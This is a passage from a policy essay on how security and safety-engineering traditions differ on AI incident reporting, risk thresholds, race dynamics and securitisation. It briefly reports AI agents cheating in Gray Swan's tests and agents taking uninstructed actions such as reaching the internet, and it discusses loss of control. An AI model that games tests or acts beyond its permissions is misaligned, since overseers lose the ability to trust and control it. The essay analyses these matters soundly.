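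Only the first three rows give a security reason for delay. The fourth is probably the most useful lesson for other companies, since any of them could make the same mistake, and it tells an attacker almost nothing. The company's reason for hiding it is legal because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would also look for an account of what engineers knew and when. Giving different information to different people helps with attackers and rivals, but the legal risk needs a separate solution, such as safe harbours.

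### Telling different people different things

Under tiered disclosure, which borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a victim would hear within hours what an agent had accessed and how to keep it out. A government agency would receive an alert within a day. Other developers would learn which safeguard had failed once its maker had a chance to repair it, and the public would eventually get an account of the causes. This approach would have served Australia better than an email to a public inbox a month later.

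The middle tier's weakness is that warnings can leak. If each company that receives a warning has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five companies and 63% with 100. Until a fix exists, very few people should therefore be told about a flaw that anyone could exploit. After that, a leak does little harm, so there is no reason to keep the group small.

Telling only a small group about an incident may leave out the people who most need the warning. Hugging Face was the victim of the best documented AI break-in and hosts models for much of the industry, yet it is not one of the large developers that negotiated the sharing agreement. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and may have similar accidents. An American security official has good reason to withhold warnings about software flaws from these companies, but teaching them to isolate a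 test properly would do little harm.

Tiered disclosure also depends on an eventual repair. A programmer can patch a flaw in software, but nobody knows a sure way to remove a model's recklessness, so details withheld until a repair might never be published. They should instead become public on a fixed date unless an independent body agrees to a delay. Developers should not make that decision alone, because they would be judging whether details that embarrass them are also a security risk. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people, still lists sharing incident information as future work.

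### Would safe harbours make companies more candid?

Suppose a developer has a near miss that the law requires it to report, and it expects a 10% chance that anyone outside will find out. The penalty for hiding the event is $1 million, which the law firm O'Melveny says is the most that SB 53 allows for a violation. The expected penalty for silence is therefore $100,000. If lawyers think a candid report would add more than that to the cost of lawsuits and bad publicity, a company that cares only about money will stay silent.

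A government can change this calculation by raising the penalty, making discovery more likely, or reducing the cost of reporting. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the expected penalty would rise to $500,000, so rules about tracing agents and keeping logs would also encourage companies to report. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they suggest making reports cheaper to prepare. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

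A safe harbour that protected a company from every consequence of an incident it reported would encourage carelessness and be unfair to victims. Hugging Face did nothing wrong and should not lose its right to compensation because OpenAI reported the incident. The NTSB's arrangement is a better model. Victims could use the logs and other facts in court but would have to prove fault without the investigators' conclusions. Regulators could also waive fines when a company promptly reported a near miss and fixed the problem, as the FAA does for some airlines that disclose their own violations.

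Aviation's exclusion of deliberate violations would be harder to copy, because an agent's "uninstructed" actions are almost by definition accidental from the developer's point of view. A careless company could therefore claim protection every time. Protection should depend on what people at the company did. A company that misconfigured a network by mistake would qualify, but one that knew its agents were reaching the internet and carried on would not. If the rule also counted what managers should have known, they would have a reason to find out what their staff had already noticed.

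But safe harbours for companies leave out a large part of what makes aviation reporting work, which is that individuals can report directly to NASA. A pilot can report a mistake, or a fault in the airline's procedures, without asking the airline. An AI researcher who sees something alarming usually has to go through their employer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to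 METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts.

OpenAI's position makes sense to a security specialist. Its models and research are targets for spies, secrets can also leak from an outside evaluator, and rules about information are useless if senior staff can ignore them for a good cause. The company could sincerely welcome criticism and still dismiss people for sending confidential material through the wrong channel. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations would worry about what the remaining employees learned from the dismissals. Someone who is unsure whether a warning counts as sensitive information may not send it, so a company can lose many useful warnings even if it doesn't forbid them.

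Both accounts could be right. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair, because neither account includes what information passed to METR or what the researchers had permission to share. But if colleagues believe that the three lost their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will be more cautious, whether or not the belief is true.

California's whistleblower rules would not remove the uncertainty. They protect employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and only if the employee reasonably believes that there is a catastrophic danger or that the company has broken the law. METR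 is not one of these recipients, so an employee who told it about a near miss would probably have to rely on the company's permission.

A company could reduce the conflict by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, which staff may speak to the evaluator and what they may share. The agreement would name someone outside their chain of command to settle doubtful cases quickly. The company would still be in control, so a government could go further and give AI researchers a confidential channel to an agency that does not regulate their employer, as pilots have had since 1976. The agency's staff would need security clearances and a well-protected computer system, because a collection of candid reports from every leading AI company would be a valuable target for spies.

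## Why do the two traditions disagree about AI policy?

The mathematics of adversaries explains why a security analyst and a safety engineer may spend the same budget differently, but not why people who study the same AI model disagree about how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. That disagreement may stem partly from rivalry between states, the clients each tradition serves, what people expect AI to become, and the political effects of calling something a security threat.

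### How rivalry changes the acceptable risk

Before engineers can show that a system is safe enough, someone has to set a risk threshold, the level of risk above which a society or regulator requires action. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) gives the example of an industrial scale for protective equipment. Equipment at the lowest of the scale's four levels may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and equipment at the highest level no more than 0.01%. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, which failed on 1.4% of attempts in Gray Swan's tests, would reach only the lowest level.

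AI has no agreed thresholds of this kind. Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead. The usual justification is that America must stay ahead of China and should therefore tolerate some unreliable systems. Khlaaf and West think this lets the armed forces adopt AI that ordinary safety engineering would reject. They also object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to produce safety targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target someone else has set.

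Khlaaf and West rely mainly on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found risk analysis. Starr thought President Truman was right to use the bomb against Japan, so he was not naive about rivalry. In their reading of a paper he published with two colleagues in 1976, engineers in a democracy estimate risks and the public's representatives decide which ones to accept, and it is a sign of autocracy when engineers do both.

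In 1981 Starr proposed thresholds of his own for nuclear power. Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, put the upper bound at 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people, about the same as the everyday risks that people accept. He wanted designers to aim much lower, at 10⁻⁸, which he also gave as 0.1 deaths a year per million. Those two figures do not match:

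10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01

A rate of 0.1 per million would be 10⁻⁷, not 10⁻⁸. The mismatch is in Starr's own abstract, and it is repeated by Khlaaf and West and in a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Starr also described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. If that risk is one in a million a year, a common estimate at the time, then he meant 10⁻⁸, but the abstract alone does not settle it.

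| Proposal | Yearly risk of death for one person | Deaths a year per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's upper bound, 1981 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, 1981 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| NRC goal for immediate deaths from reactor accidents, 1983 | About 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 |
| Starr's design target, 1981 | 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 or 0.1 |

The NRC set its goal at 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, which was then roughly 5 in 10,000 a year.

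Starr left a wide gap between his target and his upper bound because engineers could only estimate a reactor's risk. If they estimated that a reactor met the target, its true risk could be 1,000 times higher, or 10,000 times higher if the target was 10⁻⁸, before it crossed the bound. Nobody can yet estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that well, so by the same reasoning the margin for AI would have to be even wider.

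The history of the NRC's goals partly supports Khlaaf and West. In 1981 the commission held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics. It published a draft for comment in 1982, adopted goals for a trial period in 1983 and issued the final version in 1986. But American power reactors had been running since the 1950s, and for most of that time regulators had not directly asked how safe was safe enough. So AI is not unusual in lacking thresholds while it is young. The workshops also covered only power stations, and officials had set the 1968 goal for nuclear weapons accidents without consulting the public.

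Starr is an awkward authority for the argument because he worked for the electricity industry's research institute and proposed something fairly close to the self-regulation that Khlaaf and West criticise in AI. NRC describes his 1981 proposal as relying heavily on the owners' financial interest in protecting their plants. The regulator would check that owners acted on that interest and add requirements for measures that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment.

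They also associate autocracies and armed forces with too much emphasis on "societal risk", a term engineers now use for the chance that one event kills many people. Concern about such events is compatible with democracy. In 1980 the NRC's safety advisers proposed raising the number of immediate deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. One accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as much as about 4,000 accidents that killed one person each.

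### What does a shortcut buy?

Rivalry can raise the accident risk that a government will accept. Suppose a six-month safety check cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If an accident would cause a loss of 100 units, the check reduces the expected loss by 1. But the delay also raises the chance of falling behind a rival by five percentage points. If falling behind would cause a loss of 10, the delay adds 0.5 to the expected loss, and the check is worthwhile. If it would cause a loss of 40, the delay adds 2, and a government that weighs only its own gains and losses will skip the check and accept the 2% risk.

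If the rival skips its own check for the same reason, neither side gains a lead and both run the higher risk. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this outcome "mutually assured deregulation" in a paper of the same name. Abiri calls the policy behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: the lead will last, the rules slow developers down, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the loss of oversight takes away.

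Abiri rejects all three. The gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests that leads do not last long. Companies report that good rules make development smoother, and environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Weaker oversight would harm security by making disinformation and biological weapons easier to produce, and could lead governments to race to deploy systems they cannot control.

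The evidence on short leads is the strongest of the three, though countries whose models score similarly can still differ greatly in how many copies they can run. The evidence on delay is weaker. Car emissions are a loose comparison, and a check before release is supposed to delay a dangerous model.

Abiri shows that politicians and companies use rivalry as an argument against regulation. The argument is evidently strong in Washington, but it doesn't always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws it would have blocked.

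People who take rivalry seriously reply that falling behind is itself a risk, and that a safety analysis which omits it is incomplete. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it an overwhelming military advantage, like that of the American-led coalition over Iraq in 1991. He fears what an authoritarian government would do with such power, and thinks a comfortable American lead would leave time to work on safety. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a narrower argument from Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. He expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

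Safety engineers have good reason to accept the principle. In one of its 1983 goals, the NRC compared the risks of nuclear power with those of other ways to generate electricity. Its advisers had noted that pollution from a coal-fired plant could kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours, a little over a year's output from a large power station. Refusing to build a reactor can therefore lead to deaths if a coal plant replaces it.

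Somebody had estimated the deaths from coal, but people who warn about falling behind rarely say how likely that is, how bad it would be or how much time a particular shortcut would save. Their argument is also weaker for weapons than for research. Khlaaf and West point out that a model which misidentifies targets, or which an enemy can manipulate, weakens the army that adopts it. An army therefore gains little from fielding such a model first, whereas a laboratory that skips a six-month evaluation may get six months ahead.

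### Whom does each tradition serve?

Security scholars mostly advise states, while safety rules mostly protect the people exposed to a system, such as passengers, workers and neighbours. The NRC's 1983 goal for limiting immediate deaths concerns an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant. Starr wanted the operator to fund local benefits for such people, because they bore most of the risk. Export controls on chips are meant to protect the country as a whole rather than a particular group of exposed people.

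The two kinds of client clashed when Anthropic asked the American government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on government systems.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported. The ruling still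 stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

A safety engineer would usually want a manufacturer to keep some influence over its product so that the manufacturer can correct faults and stop dangerous uses. One of the main objections to publishing a model's weights is that the developer loses this influence. A military planner would see the same influence as a risk, because a supplier, or someone who hacks or coerces it, could change or withdraw a tool in the middle of a war. This is a version of the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude always to work when ordered, while Anthropic wanted it never to work for two purposes.

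The case is good evidence that clients matter, but Anthropic is an imperfect representative of the people at risk. It sells to governments, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies must keep the lead in AI. The people whom an autonomous weapon might hit had no part in the negotiations. By Khlaaf and West's reasoning, Congress should decide which military uses are acceptable, rather than a company or the military alone.

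The military uses safety engineering too. The Pentagon has its own system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and compare the remaining risk with set thresholds. Khlaaf and West argue that military AI programmes have neglected such methods in favour of general capability tests. They also warn that using commercial models gives attackers more ways into military systems, so they share some of the Pentagon's concern about suppliers. The same institution can evidently want advice from both traditions, though it may favour one when it is in a hurry.

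### What do they expect AI to become?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because after a method is invented, companies must still build useful products and people must reorganise their work around them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, since they had to change their layouts and train their workers differently.

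If AI spreads like this, regulators have time to learn from mistakes, as they did in aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks and defending itself. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations, because this would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

Others expect one project to gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring rivals with sabotage, which makes sense only if such a lead is possible.

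The two sides can agree on how far ahead a country is and still disagree about how much the lead matters. Suppose one laboratory stays six months ahead of another. If research always goes at the same speed, its lead is worth six months of work. But if AI does more and more of the research, so that its speed doubles every six months, the lead after two years is worth

(6 / ln 2) × (2⁴ − 2³) ≈ 69 months

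of work at the original speed, or nearly six years. The figures are invented, and the laboratory would still have to turn its results into weapons or products, which is the step that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

These expectations lead to different advice on all four of the policy questions:

| Question | If adoption takes decades | If a lead could be decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | A delay of a few months matters little | A delay of a few months could matter more than anything else |
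| Open weights | Publish most models, so that defenders can adapt | Keep the best models from rivals |
| Evaluation | Test each use where it happens | Test the model before anyone uses it, even inside the company |
| Incidents | Learn from near misses over many years | Treat a serious loss of control as an emergency, because there may be no second chance |

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations will determine the pace of its effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They are therefore closer to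 their opponents on what AI can do than on how quickly it will change the world.

Slow adoption is not always reassuring, because defences are adopted slowly too. An attacker needs only a computer and a model, whereas a hospital may take years to replace its old machines.

The best evidence that expectations drive the wider dispute about AI risk comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for the study, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its view much after long discussions. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the groups were far closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, which the worried group put at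 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

But expectations about AI don't divide neatly by tradition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Aschenbrenner both expect superintelligence, but the institute wants a treaty to stop it and Aschenbrenner wants America to build it first. Khlaaf and West, who argue from safety engineering, are sceptical about what AI can do, and wrote in 2025 that the kind of network behind current models cannot solve tasks unlike those in its training data. That claim is hard to maintain now that AI agents have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Their argument that someone should set thresholds doesn't depend on it, because more capable systems need thresholds too.

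### What does the word "security" do?

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) to explain what happens when someone calls a problem a security problem. A speaker, usually a powerful one, says that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or something else that an audience values. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If not, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to return problems to ordinary politics, where more people can take part in the decision.

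Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that securitisation theory includes too little about the audience and the circumstances, which often determine whether a speaker succeeds. Didier Bigo pointed out that police, border officials and people who run databases can turn migration into a security matter through their routine work, without anyone making a dramatic speech. Lene Hansen objected in 2000 that a theory about speech leaves out people who cannot safely speak, such as women threatened with honour killings. Rita Floyd has argued that securitisation can be morally right if the threat is real, so someone has to investigate the threat as well as the speech.

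AI fits the original theory only partly. Members of Congress are publicly debating how to regulate it, the Commerce Department is accepting comments on its chip rule, and judges have reviewed the designation of Anthropic. None of this is emergency government. Bigo's version fits better, because export licences, supply-chain designations and the choice of a Pentagon official to design incident reporting have each moved decisions towards security officials through fairly ordinary procedures. A new name can also change little. The British institute, for example, still works on misaligned behaviour.

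The NRC's safety goals suggest another reason why security matters leave public debate. The 1983 policy omitted sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because, in the commission's view, there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". The commission promised to keep those risks very low but gave no number, and nobody had to declare an emergency for this to happen. Outsiders need an estimate of the risk to compare with a public threshold, and analysts struggle to produce one when an attacker can adapt. Securitisation theory and the difficulty of estimating risk from adversaries may therefore each partly explain the same events.

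The word "safety" has political effects too. Vice President J.D. Vance said in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, but that building things such as reliable power plants would. Khlaaf and West reply that safety engineering is how power plants become reliable. They partly blame the AI safety field for making safety easier to dismiss, because in their view it has made the word mean speculation about the goals of future models. Some in that field now describe loss of control as a threat to national security instead. This may get them more attention from governments, but it could also subject the evidence to military secrecy, in addition to the commercial secrecy that already protects AI companies.

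### Harm without an attacker or a fault

Rivalry can also cause harm that nobody intends, even when no system fails. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that analysts who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents look only at the last step before the harm. They propose adding a structural view, which means studying how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives change the technology. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

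A historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent account, this helped push governments with mainly defensive aims into a larger war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

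AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. Suppose it became much better at finding submarines by analysing data from many sensors. A state that relied on submarines to retaliate might fear losing them and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI.

Structure can also contribute to events that look like simple accidents. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because a car that kept stopping suddenly would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

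The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published nine months after their article, gave a more complicated explanation. It found that the probable cause was that the safety driver was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also cited Uber's poor safety culture and found that the software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Competition was therefore one of several causes, and it contributed through decisions that people at Uber could have made differently.

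The structural view helps explain why the two traditions can give different advice about the same race. In the example of the skipped safety check, a security analyst will point to the rival and a safety engineer to the missing check. Both are right, but neither government can solve the problem alone. A government that restores its check may fall behind, and winning the race without it would still leave the government with an unchecked model. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommend shared rules and institutions, as in the treaties that limited missile defences and protected the ozone layer. They admit that such agreements are hard to reach, because the parties must define the problem, monitor each other and punish cheating.

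Both traditions already include some structural theories, such as Jervis's security dilemma and the engineer Jens Rasmussen's account of how pressure to save money and effort pushes organisations towards the limits of safe operation. But each tends to leave out the structure the other studies. Safety engineers often end their analysis at the regulator without considering what a rival state will do, while security scholars often treat a state as a single actor and don't ask which manager ignored a warning.

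A structural explanation can also excuse too much. The leading AI companies face much the same competition, yet their agents cheated at very different rates in Gray Swan's tests. Competition alone can't account for differences that large, so choices inside the companies must matter too.

### Has anyone asked the two communities?

No published survey appears to have put the same questions about AI policy to security scholars and safety engineers. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, with a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 safety practices. Almost all supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. But the survey grouped people by employer, so it can't show whether the two traditions differ. People who agree that a company should assess risks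 may also disagree about which risks to assess or who should see the results.

Without such a survey, the evidence for these explanations comes mostly from documents and individual disputes, which tend to feature people with strong views. An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could describe the same model and the same chance of an accident to members of both communities, and tell half of each group that a rival state was three months behind. If rivalry is the main cause of the disagreement, the two communities should give similar answers when they aren't told about a rival. If they still differ, researchers could vary who bears the harm, how quickly AI is likely to spread, and whether they call the problem one of safety or security.
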